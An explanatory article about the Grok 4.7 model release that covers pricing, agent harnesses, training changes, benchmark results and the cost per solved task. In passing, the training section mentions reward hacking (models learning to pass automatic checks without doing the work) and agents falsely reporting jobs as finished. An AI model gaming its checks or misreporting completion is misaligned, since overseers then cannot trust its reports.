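# Grok 4.7: SpaceXAI's September 2026 Model for Coding and Knowledge Work

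## What SpaceXAI released in September 2026

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce text of its own. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026, 40 days after its predecessor, Grok 4.6. The company aims it at programmers and people who do what it calls knowledge work, such as drafting contracts, building financial models and preparing presentations. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), describes it as the company's most capable model for both groups, one that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its own work more carefully. It costs the same as Grok 4.6, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word.

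Grok 4.7 accepts text and images, such as a screenshot of a broken web page or a scanned letter, but returns only text. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 500,000 tokens. The announcement omits these figures. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Grok 4.7*, published by a reseller of model access, relays them from SpaceXAI's developer documentation, and they match the company's specification page for the previous model, xAI's *grok-4.6*. Users can set how much the model reasons before it answers to low, medium, high or xhigh (extra high).

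Grok 4.7's reported knowledge cutoff is May 2026. Its training data stops at about that point, so later information has to come from a web search or a file. SpaceXAI's announcement does not include a cutoff date, so this figure is less certain than the others.

### One coding task, from request to fix

Most of the terms used in discussing Grok 4.7 refer to stages of a single process. For example, suppose an online shop sometimes sends customers the same confirmation email twice. A developer opens a coding tool that runs on Grok 4.7 and asks it to find and fix the cause.

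Software first splits the request into tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a line of code takes several. As a rule of thumb, four tokens equal three English words, so a 500,000-token context window holds about 375,000 words. The model generates its output one token at a time, and SpaceXAI charges for both input and output tokens.

The model can only produce tokens, so it relies on a harness to open the shop's files and run the shop's code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs its steps. It sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model might first output a request to search the files for the code that sends email. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. In its next three outputs, the model might request to open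 one of the files, make an edit, and run the shop's automatic tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the history, so the model can use it in the next output. A model that works through a task this way, over many steps and with tools, is an agent. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request.

This arrangement becomes harder to sustain on long tasks because the history keeps growing. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the history holds 200,000 tokens after 40 steps and fills Grok 4.7's window after 100. Each step starts from the full history, so the total the model has to process grows even faster, reaching 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 4.1 million tokens, by step 40. Providers reduce the bill by storing the unchanged part and charging less for it, as xAI did for Grok 4.6. Harnesses often compress older steps into a summary, which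 can drop something that matters, such as the fact that the agent had already ruled out the payment page at step 12. Partly for this reason, one model can do well on a task in one harness and badly in another.

Reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model uses to reason before it produces an output. At low effort, the agent in the example might find the line that sends the email, add a check for duplicates and stop. At xhigh, it might consider several possible causes (a customer who clicked twice, a slow reply from the payment company that triggered a second attempt, two servers that picked up the same order) and test each one. The extra reasoning takes time and adds to the output the customer pays for. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting. The main results table in SpaceXAI's announcement compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh, apart from one coding score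 at high, with Grok 4.6 at high and rival models at a setting called max.

The two remaining terms concern the model's training, which takes place before the developer uses it. In the first and largest phase, the model is given enormous quantities of text, much of it code, and its internal numbers are adjusted to make it better at predicting the next token. The result is the base model. Given half of the shop's email code, a base model could write a plausible second half, but this phase doesn't train it to find a fault over dozens of steps. Companies often build several releases on one base model (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). SpaceXAI made a new, larger one for Grok 4.7.

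Reinforcement learning comes next. The trainers might take a bug like the double email and write a test that passes only if each order produces exactly one message. The model attempts the fix many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of steps in successful attempts more likely. Repeating this over a great many tasks turns a text predictor into a model that can complete tasks. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 this way for longer than Grok 4.6, and on harder problems.

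SpaceXAI also trained the model specifically for its own harness, Grok Bot. Deutscher describes Grok Bot as a set of resources for splitting complex work among agents that run in parallel and check one another's output. For the online shop, one agent could trace the payment code while another wrote the test.

### Where people could use it

On launch day SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.7 in two coding tools of its own. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Grok Build was then a tool for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The company also offered the model through the Grok API, which lets other firms send requests from their own software and pay by the token. The announcement says the model is also available through coding harnesses from other companies, cloud platforms and "model routers" (services that pass requests on to many models), but it doesn't name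 any of them.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, began adding the model to its Copilot coding assistant on the same day. Its notice of 21 September said the rollout would be gradual (GitHub, 2026). The rollout covered the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, and included Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains, Xcode and Eclipse, as well as Copilot's own app, command line and cloud agent. Administrators of Business and Enterprise plans can control whether their staff have access. Copilot customers pay SpaceXAI's list price for the model.

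The dates are less certain for the consumer Grok apps and for Amazon Bedrock, which lets Amazon's cloud customers rent models from many developers. SpaceXAI's section on availability mentions neither. Bedrock did carry the previous model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 lands on Amazon Bedrock, putting xAI inside AWS's AI storefront* (2026) reported the listing on 19 August, a week after Grok 4.6 came out. The providers' own pages establish that programmers could use Grok 4.7 on 21 September, but not that everyone who chats with Grok on a phone could.

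### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

The Grok series began at xAI, a startup that Musk founded. Deutscher recounts that Musk merged xAI with the social network X in 2025, and that the combined company later became part of SpaceX, which gave SpaceX the Grok models and several data centres. The AI business kept the name xAI until July 2026, when it became SpaceXAI. Many people continued to use the old name, as GitHub did in its September notice.

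SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Faisal (2026) in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*. The two companies were working together before the deal was final. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, the model before Grok 4.6, it said it had trained the model alongside Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* already described Cursor as acquired. The purchase formally closed on 14 August 2026, according to *SpaceX整合AI编程版图* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 环球网, two days after the release of Grok 4.6 and a little over five weeks before Grok 4.7.

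When SpaceX acquired Cursor, it got a popular editor, a harness that programmers liked, and CursorBench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks that Cursor had developed. SpaceXAI put its CursorBench results at the top of the Grok 4.7 announcement, so the most prominent evidence for the model's coding ability comes from a benchmark that SpaceXAI's parent company owns.

The purchase complicated Cursor's position as a provider of competing companies' models. In August OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI later extended that deadline without setting a new one. Cursor still offers models from Anthropic and Google, along with several open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them.

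Both the unit and the editor have changed names since the launch. On 4 October, Musk posted that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported this the same day. By the end of November the unit was making announcements under the new name, including one on 30 November that retired the Cursor brand. The Cursor editor is now the Grok Build desktop app, and the older terminal tool has become its companion.

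The terminal tool changed more than the editor. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) points out that the editor kept the agent harness that had made it popular. The terminal tool now runs on that harness too, and SpaceXAI also rewrote the app from scratch. Faisal reports that the company told customers a small team using Grok Build's own agents had finished the job in a few weeks, when it had expected the work to take several months. Cursor and Grok Build were still separate products when Grok 4.7 came out in September, and the launch results use their names to refer to those separate products.

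### The models it competes with

SpaceXAI measured Grok 4.7 mainly against models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Claude Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's entry in the main results table and the most expensive model there. Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, belongs to a family that Axios, in its report on Grok 4.5, described as the company's top line until recently. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in August 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 had matched it on a broad index of nine benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra is newer, and Deutscher called it OpenAI's latest model the day Grok 4.7 came out.

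In August, Cognition, a startup that makes a coding agent, judged that Grok 4.6 had passed GPT-5.6 Sol but was slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version before Fable 5.1. Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports both statements.

The launch announcement compares Grok 4.7 with different rivals in different places. The main table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 appears in the chart that plots CursorBench scores against cost. GPT-6 Astra appears only in separate charts for two tests of professional office work and one of electrical engineering. The only OpenAI model in SpaceXAI's published coding comparisons is therefore the older one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

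## Three views of what Grok 4.7 amounts to

People who assessed Grok 4.7 at its launch used much the same numbers but made different comparisons. SpaceXAI compares the model's price and speed with those of rival models. Commentators who call it late compare its abilities with those of the best models on the market. Those who worry about cost compare what a task costs on Grok 4.7 with what the same task costs on Grok 4.6.

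### Close to the leaders for less money

SpaceXAI described Grok 4.7 at the top of its launch announcement as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models." It also called the model "highly competitive in its class" and, on CursorBench 4.0, "at the frontier in price-performance", meaning that no other model on its chart scored higher for the same money or less. The company did not call Grok 4.7 the best model available.

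The launch table partly supports this. Grok 4.7 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on all seven tests, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on five and higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on three. "Half" the price is, if anything, an understatement. Grok 4.7's list price is half of GPT-5.6 Sol's for input and less than a third for output. Compared with Fable 5.1, it is a fifth for input and about an eighth for output. The speed claim is harder to check because the announcement has no speed figures for rival models and doesn't identify the "comparable" ones.

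Musk had made nearly the same pitch in July for Grok 4.5, which he called "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Axios noted that the company claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, though not the largest and latest, which Musk expected to pass soon. On 15 August he wrote that Grok 4.7 "has a good chance of exceeding all current models in intelligence", a post quoted in Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7*, an article on a vendor's blog. He also admitted that a competitor was ahead in overall intelligence. That is more careful than the flat prediction The Standard attributed to him. SpaceXAI was more modest still in its September announcement, where it didn't claim to have passed every competitor.

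Grok 4.7 may not need to match the top models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), published the day after Grok 4.6 came out, argued that price was becoming a decisive advantage for many users and that AI companies had begun to compete on more than raw intelligence. A firm that wants thousands of routine code changes a week has little reason to pay for the top model if a cheaper one can make them.

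Some of the trade press repeated the price claim in a stronger form. SpaceXAI had written "half the price", but Daws (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 targets coding at reduced token cost*, described the model as working "at half the operating cost of rival systems". Operating cost also depends on how many tokens a job takes, so a model at half the price may not cost half as much to run.

### Bigger, but late

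The news site Decrypt put the opposing view in the title of its launch report, *xAI Launches Grok 4.7. It's Bigger, But Late to the AI Frontier Party*. The case for this view starts with SpaceXAI's own table, where Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 on four of the seven tests the company chose to publish, despite a larger base model and longer training. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 for long autonomous tasks, but the widest gap, about 20 percentage points, is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the company labels "multi-hour terminal work".

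Grok 4.7 came first in the table on two tests, legal work and electrical engineering. But Deutscher pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the table leaves out, scored higher on electrical engineering.

This view of the company is older than Grok 4.7. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, some of them anonymous, who said some xAI staff were coding with Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok. Some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Peers wrote "How about that?" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, in response to the news that SpaceX's AI unit had products of value to businesses.

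Latent Space (2026), a publication for AI engineers, judged Grok 4.5 equivalent to GPT-5.5 but noted that OpenAI would launch GPT-5.6 the next day. It also wrote that SpaceXAI was moving faster than any other leading lab. Both judgements can be true, because a company can catch up quickly and still release models that trail its rivals' newest ones.

Something similar happened in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released five new models between them, with lower prices as a main selling point. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, costs 40 percent less than Opus 5 and matches Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Last Week in AI (2026). That hurts SpaceXAI's case more than another expensive model with record scores would have. The launch table compares Grok 4.7's price with Fable 5.1's, and buyers who wanted work of Fable 5.1's quality soon had another option.

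SpaceXAI arrived after its rivals, but the critics have a weaker case if "late" means far behind. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point below Fable 5 and two below Opus 5. Artificial Analysis concluded that SpaceXAI was back at the frontier alongside OpenAI, "behind only Anthropic".

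### The same price and a larger bill

Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) focuses on cost rather than rankings and advises readers to "budget by task, not by token". A customer's bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. SpaceXAI kept the price the same, but Digital Matters cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which the new model's output ran to roughly double the tokens its predecessor had needed for the same tasks. At $6 per million output tokens, a job that takes 50,000 output tokens costs 30 cents for output. If the next model takes 100,000 tokens for the same job, the customer pays 60 cents.

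The increase in cost per task depends on the reasoning effort. Digital Matters' larger figure, a doubling, compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, its default. With both models at high, the increase is about 47 percent, which is the fairer figure for a customer who keeps the default setting. But nearly all the advertised results come from xhigh, so a customer who wants those results should expect the cost to come closer to doubling.

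Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, writes that on benchmarks of long tasks the model "fails more often than it succeeds", and that a team doing legal work should plan for roughly five runs per success (1 divided by the legal success rate of 0.196 is 5.1).

That estimate assumes that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. If Grok 4.7 reliably completes one legal task in five and never completes the other four, rerunning the failed tasks only adds to the cost. The estimate is also a poor argument for choosing a different model, because the same calculation gives about 15 runs for Fable 5.1 and 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the scores in SpaceXAI's table. Cross does have a good argument against giving any of these models long legal tasks unsupervised.

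### How a model can trail and still be the best buy

Much of the apparent conflict comes from mixing different comparisons. Grok 4.7 can cost more per task than Grok 4.6 and less than Fable 5.1. Deutscher reports that it cost less per CursorBench task than Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but notes that SpaceX tested those two in versions that favor quality over low cost. Grok 4.7 can also be the sensible purchase even if it is weaker than Fable 5.1.

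Whether it is depends largely on what it costs to check the work. Suppose, in an invented example, that one model costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 45 percent of the time, while a stronger one costs $12 and succeeds 55 percent of the time. Assume too that attempts are independent and that someone checks every result. The average cost of a success is then the price of an attempt plus the cost of checking it, divided by the success rate. If checking is free, a success costs about $9 with the cheaper model and $22 with the stronger one. If each check takes $50 of an expert's time, a success costs $120 with the cheaper model and about $113 with the stronger one. The two models break even when a check costs $32.

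A programmer whose automated tests catch most bugs is usually well below a threshold like that, while a lawyer who has to read every clause of a draft contract is probably above it. SpaceXAI's price advantage should therefore matter most in routine, well-tested coding and less in professional work where errors are hard to spot.

### What remains in dispute

Some disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them.

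SpaceXAI's promise of more careful self-checking matters most on long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. Self-checking helps by letting the agent recover from some mistakes. An average score can't show how often Grok 4.7 does this, but repeated runs of the same tasks would, along with records of which errors the model caught.

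The value of a coding comparison depends heavily on who ran the test and which rivals they included, and SpaceXAI's own comparisons are weak on both counts. But outside tests can become outdated. Latent Space reported in July that OpenAI's evaluation team considered SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, saturated or terminally flawed. The most useful evidence would come from independent testers who ran newer tasks on the models customers could buy at the time.

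Professional work is harder to judge because the results are mixed. Grok 4.7 leads Fable 5.1 by wide margins in law and electrical engineering but trails it in clinical reasoning. Two of the office-work tests report Elo scores, which are computed from pairwise comparisons and can't be compared across lists. For example, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 1,753 in August on its version of GDPval, a test built from professionals' tasks, while SpaceXAI's September chart lists the same model at 1,605. Only comparisons within a single list can show whether Grok 4.7 is ahead, and graders would need to know the profession to say whether its documents are fit to use.

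Settling the argument over cost requires the total cost of completing each task, reported with the effort setting and the score. It also requires the same figures for rivals at their cheaper settings, because a comparison with Fable 5.1 at max doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 at a lower setting would have been good enough for less.

Trustworthiness depends partly on whether users can believe the model. Cross cites Artificial Analysis figures of 47 percent accuracy and a 29 percent hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge. A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. Trustworthiness also depends on what the model will help people do. Writing about Grok 4.5, the software engineer Addy Osmani praised the engineering but described concern about harmful content, attention from regulators, and users who refused to adopt the model because of who owns it. Osmani argued that trust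 and safety are "part of the product" and asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance. The company says Grok 4.7 has an entirely new set of safeguards. Outside attempts to break them would be better evidence than the company's own refusal scores, and tests of whether the model cheats on its tasks would help assess both kinds of trust.

Grok 4.7's gains over Grok 4.6 don't show whether SpaceXAI is catching up, because its rivals were improving too. When Musk wrote in August that Grok 4.7 might exceed "all current models", Anthropic's Fable was at version 5. By launch day, SpaceXAI was comparing Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1. The strongest evidence that SpaceXAI was catching up is the August index, on which Grok 4.6 scored 5 points more than Grok 4.5, released about a month earlier, and 23 more than Grok 4.3. Continuing that comparison would require measuring the gap between Grok and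 the leading model at each release, on the same version of the index.

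## Training for longer autonomous work and self-review

An agent that works alone for hours may lose track of something it found in the first hour, or report that a job is finished when it isn't. SpaceXAI's launch announcement lists five changes to Grok 4.7's training that bear on such failures, but it covers them in four sentences and gives no figures. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a technical document from August, gives more detail about the previous model's training and test results, and offers some idea of what the new changes involve.

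### A larger base model

Grok 4.6 extended Grok 4.5 and belongs to SpaceXAI's "1.5T-scale" family, where T stands for trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model.

A model with more parameters can store more of the patterns in its training text, so it tends to make fewer mistakes at each step. A better base model also helps reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. Suppose the trainers run 64 attempts at a hard task. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one attempt will succeed, so the task usually teaches the model nothing. If a better base model succeeds once in 100 tries, that chance rises to 47 percent.

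SpaceXAI's announcement describes the new base model only as "larger". The figure of 2.1 trillion parameters comes from Musk, and Mullick (2026) reported it in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* on 28 July, almost eight weeks before the launch. It would make Grok 4.7 about 40 percent larger than Grok 4.6. Musk was probably in a position to know, since a company has to fix the size of a base model before training it. But The Standard reported that he also predicted the model would be slightly slower to serve, whereas SpaceXAI announced that it runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6. Even a correct total would be only a rough indication of ability, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

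Musk has also said that SpaceX's engineering data went into the model, though so far his statement is the only evidence for this. Records of real projects could help with long tasks because they show how a design changes through failed tests and revisions, which finished documents usually leave out. SpaceXAI doesn't mention this data in the launch announcement. Its card for Grok 4.6 lists "high-quality engineering corpora" among that model's training material without naming their owner, although it does name Cursor as the source of anonymized records of how people work in the editor.

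### Practice on tasks that take hours

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 with a longer and harder run of reinforcement learning, weighted "toward problems that take many hours to complete." The company doesn't specify whether it means hours for a person or for the model.

Harder tasks matter because this kind of training depends on differences in score between attempts at the same task. If a model fixes the online shop's double email every time, all its attempts get the same score, and training has no better attempt to favour. As the model improves, this happens with more of its old tasks, so the trainers have to find tasks it still sometimes fails.

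Long tasks also reward habits that short ones don't. An agent with a ten-minute job loses little if it takes no notes and tests nothing until the end. On a ten-hour job, the same agent may spend eight hours building on an error it made in the second hour. But one score at the end of 1,000 steps doesn't show which steps contributed to it, so the trainers need many attempts to separate good habits from luck, and each attempt can take hours. This may partly explain the longer run.

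SpaceXAI said the practice tasks for Grok 4.6 covered office work and general coding, with special environments for web development, computer-aided design and tuning kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. Before that stage, Grok 4.5 models generated worked examples for Grok 4.6 to imitate, and automated checks screened out faulty ones. How much of this process SpaceXAI reused for Grok 4.7 isn't clear from the launch announcement.

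### Checking the work

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 is also "better at verifying its own work". In the online shop, a careful agent would place a test order, click the button twice and count the emails before reporting success.

How much self-review helps depends on how good the check is. Suppose an agent's first draft is right half the time. When it finds a fault, it redoes the draft once, again with a 50 percent chance of getting it right. If its check catches 80 percent of wrong drafts and never rejects a right one, the final draft is right 70 percent of the time. If the check catches only 20 percent of wrong drafts, the final draft is right 55 percent of the time.

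An agent also has to work out why something failed. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.6*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a programmer with long, multi-step jobs complained that when one method failed, Grok 4.6 immediately tried another without finding out why. The new method often bypassed the real problem, so mistakes accumulated even when the workaround ran. This is one user's experience, but more frequent checks wouldn't fix the weakness it describes.

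Self-checking can also fail if the model misreads the request, because the tests it writes will probably contain the same misreading. Training against automatic checks can teach a model to pass them without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Long histories and context compaction

SpaceXAI says the model is also better at "managing longer context". Its context window is no larger than Grok 4.6's, so the improvement must come from using the context better. For example, an agent at step 90 should still use what it found at step 12.

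The longest jobs don't fit in any context window, so harnesses use a method called context compaction. When the history nears the limit, the harness has the model summarize the older steps, then replaces those steps with the summary and keeps the most recent ones in full.

SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't describe the company's own version of this, but a hypothetical example shows how repeated compaction can lose information. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens and a harness compacts the history at 400,000, keeping the last ten steps and a 20,000-token summary of everything before them. The history shrinks to 70,000 tokens, which leaves room for 66 more steps before the next compaction. A 1,000-step job would go through 14 compactions. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has a 49 percent chance of surviving all 14. At 99 percent per summary, that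 chance rises to 87 percent.

Training can improve those odds. If the harness compacts the history during reinforcement learning, attempts with good summaries succeed more often, and training strengthens that way of summarizing. The agent can also write important facts to a file and read them later, which works best if the file is kept from one day to the next.

### How Grok Bot divides a job

Grok Bot gives its agents that kind of lasting storage. SpaceXAI launched the harness on 11 August, about six weeks before Grok 4.7, and trained the new model to "natively understand" it. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes it as a team of "always-on agents", called Bots, that began as an internal prototype. The Bots work on a cloud computer with a browser, a file system and a terminal. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, the computer keeps their files and logins, so a user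 can assign a task, shut down their own machine and continue the conversation later from a phone.

According to 龙 in *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, SpaceXAI compares the arrangement to a small team. A lead Bot coordinates specialists that handle jobs such as the inbox, expense claims, recruitment or bug fixes. The specialists hand tasks to one another and share context, so the user doesn't have to relay messages between them.

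Dividing the work also keeps any one context window from filling as quickly, because each Bot has its own conversation and memory (Copes, *A deep dive into Grok Bot*). Suppose one Bot reads 300,000 tokens of payment logs to find out when the duplicate emails began, then sends the lead Bot a 2,000-token summary. The lead Bot's history grows by 2,000 tokens instead of 300,000, so it can work for much longer before it needs compaction.

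Like a summary, the specialist's handover may leave out a detail the lead Bot needs. Having Bots review one another's work helps, but Bots that run on the same model are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who think differently.

Training inside the harness could let the model practise the decisions this setup requires, such as when to delegate, what to pass on and when to ask for approval. It could also prepare the model for work with no clear end. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that "persists beyond any one session" and can start work without a prompt. SpaceXAI credits the harness training with improving conversation and general knowledge work, but doesn't claim that it improved coding.

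Programmers could also run agents in parallel through workflows with several background subagents, each handling part of a main agent's job. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, has an 8 August entry for instructions on running these workflows.

### When a penalty on length backfires

Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for about 12 September but postponed it that day, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026). He said the model gave up too early on hard problems, possibly because its trainers had penalized long responses too heavily during reinforcement learning, and that it needed a few more days. The outlet paraphrased his post in Chinese, so his exact wording is less certain than the gist.

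Trainers have good reason to discourage long outputs, because every token adds time and expense, and rewarding only success does not encourage brevity. SpaceXAI had promoted Grok 4.6 as reaching results "with fewer steps and fewer output tokens" than other frontier models.

Such a penalty can teach a model to stop too early. As an illustration, not SpaceXAI's formula, suppose the reward is the chance of success minus a penalty for every 1,000 tokens. The model can stop at 20,000 tokens with a 50 percent chance of success, or check its work and use 80,000 tokens with a 70 percent chance. At a penalty of 0.005, stopping gives a reward of 0.50 − 0.005 × 20 = 0.40 and checking gives 0.70 − 0.005 × 80 = 0.30, so the model learns to stop even though it fails more often. At a penalty of 0.001, the rewards are 0.48 and 0.62, so it learns to check. The two rewards are equal at a penalty of about 0.0033.

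A long task in the same example takes 400,000 tokens to do properly, with a 60 percent chance of success. Stopping at 20,000 tokens lowers that chance to 10 percent.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Medium task, stop early | Medium task, check | Long task, stop early | Long task, carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −1.40 |
| 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

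At a penalty of 0.002, the model learns to check its work on the medium task and to abandon the long one. A penalty that works well for shorter tasks can therefore be too heavy for tasks that take many hours, which SpaceXAI had shifted its training toward. It is a guess that this happened to Grok 4.7, but it would explain why the trouble appeared on hard problems. Lowering the penalty or scaling it to the task would address this, but the model might then keep checking long after it has the answer.

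### Testing whether the model still stops early

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after the reported delay and said that it "works longer on difficult tasks". The model scored nearly twice as high as Grok 4.6 on the multi-hour tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and it uses more output tokens on the same work. Both results are consistent with a fix, but they compare Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6, not with the version Musk held back.

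The launch table also mixes the effect of training with that of extra reasoning, because Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 mostly ran at different effort settings. Grok 4.7 leads by 11 points on the electrical engineering test in that table, but in SpaceXAI's August card, Grok 4.6 gained 7 points just by moving from high to xhigh effort.

SWE-Marathon would be a better test of early stopping, because its software projects can take several hours and millions of tokens, and its scoring is designed to resist shortcuts. In results from the testing company Abundant AI, which SpaceXAI included in the card, Grok 4.6 completed 31.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 42.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. The rivals ran in their own companies' harnesses, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison with Grok 4.5 is more informative. Grok 4.6 scored only 2.5 points higher than Grok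 4.5 on SWE-Marathon, but about 12 points higher on DeepSWE, another coding test.

A higher SWE-Marathon score wouldn't by itself show that Grok 4.7 is less likely to quit too soon, because a stronger base model could also raise the score. Testers would need to run both models at the same effort and separate the failed runs that hit a time or token limit from those in which the model declared the job done. They could then resume the runs that the model had declared done, with an instruction to check the work and continue. If many of these runs then succeeded, the model had been capable of the tasks and had stopped too early. The testers should also give the same instruction to some successful runs, to see how often it leads the model to spoil correct work.

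## Coding results on CursorBench 4.0 and other tests

SpaceXAI cited three tests to support its claims about Grok 4.7's coding ability. CursorBench 4.0 has the closest ties to the company, because Cursor writes the tasks, runs the models and publishes the results. Outside testers can run the other two, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### How Cursor builds its test

CursorBench tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tool Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the agent request that produced it. Each match gives Cursor a task and a known good answer. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's private code, so their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data than answers to tests drawn from public projects.

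The requests are short, as busy developers' requests tend to be. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about how Cursor evaluates models, describes one task that is just an error trace with the word "fix". The model has to work out what the developer wanted, and several different changes might be acceptable. Fixed automated tests could reject some of those, so Cursor has agents grade the results. That lets it use vaguer, more realistic tasks, but a grading agent can misjudge an answer.

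Cursor replaces or extends the tasks every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing code, restructuring it and fixing bugs. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 added planning, code review, questions about how a codebase works, instruction following and harder tool use. Jain wrote that even the version 3 tasks fit in a single session, and that Cursor planned to adapt the test to agents that run for much longer.

According to Cursor, version 4.0 added long problems that involve investigating a fault, working out a developer's intent, managing jobs and keeping to a design. The leaderboard doesn't list the length of the tasks, but it lists the average number of steps each model took. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort averaged 48 steps per task on version 3.2 and 99 on version 4.0. Its score fell from 67.2 to 41.7 percent, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 70.0 to 46.6 percent.

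### Scores at launch and at equal effort

Claude Fable 5.1 led SpaceXAI's comparison on CursorBench 4.0 with 51.8 percent. Opus 5 scored 46.6 percent, Grok 4.7 46.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.7 and Grok 4.6 40.4. Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 are effectively tied, as Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Cursor's leaderboard doesn't list the number of tasks in the test, but with 300 tasks, for example, a score of 46 percent would have a standard error of about 2.9 points.

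The 5.9-point gain is the difference between Grok 4.7's score at xhigh and Grok 4.6's score at high. Cursor also ran both models at all four settings, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Effort | Grok 4.6 score | Grok 4.7 score | Grok 4.6 cost per task | Grok 4.7 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.4% | 33.1% | $2.25 | $1.58 |
| Medium | 36.1% | 41.6% | $3.48 | $3.49 |
| High | 40.4% | 43.9% | $5.20 | $4.69 |
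| Xhigh | 41.4% | 46.3% | $6.10 | $6.01 |

Grok 4.7 scores 3.5 to 5.5 points higher than Grok 4.6 at the three upper effort settings, but no higher at low. This is consistent with training that concentrated on long problems, since a model that stops early has little chance to use what it learned from them. Grok 4.7 at medium also scores slightly higher than Grok 4.6 at xhigh and costs a little over half as much.

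### What a solved task costs

The 46.3 percent score cost $6.01 per task, or about $12.98 per solved task. The high setting scored 43.9 percent at $4.69 per task, or about $10.68 per solved task. Dividing $4.69 by 46.3 percent gives $10.13, which is too low for either setting because it combines the cost of one with the score of the other.

The table below shows each setting's cost divided by its score. This calculation treats the score as the share of tasks solved, which is an approximation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, calls the figure a "correctness score", and graders may give partial credit.

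| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 46.3% | $6.01 | $12.98 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 43.9% | $4.69 | $10.68 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% | $5.20 | $12.87 |
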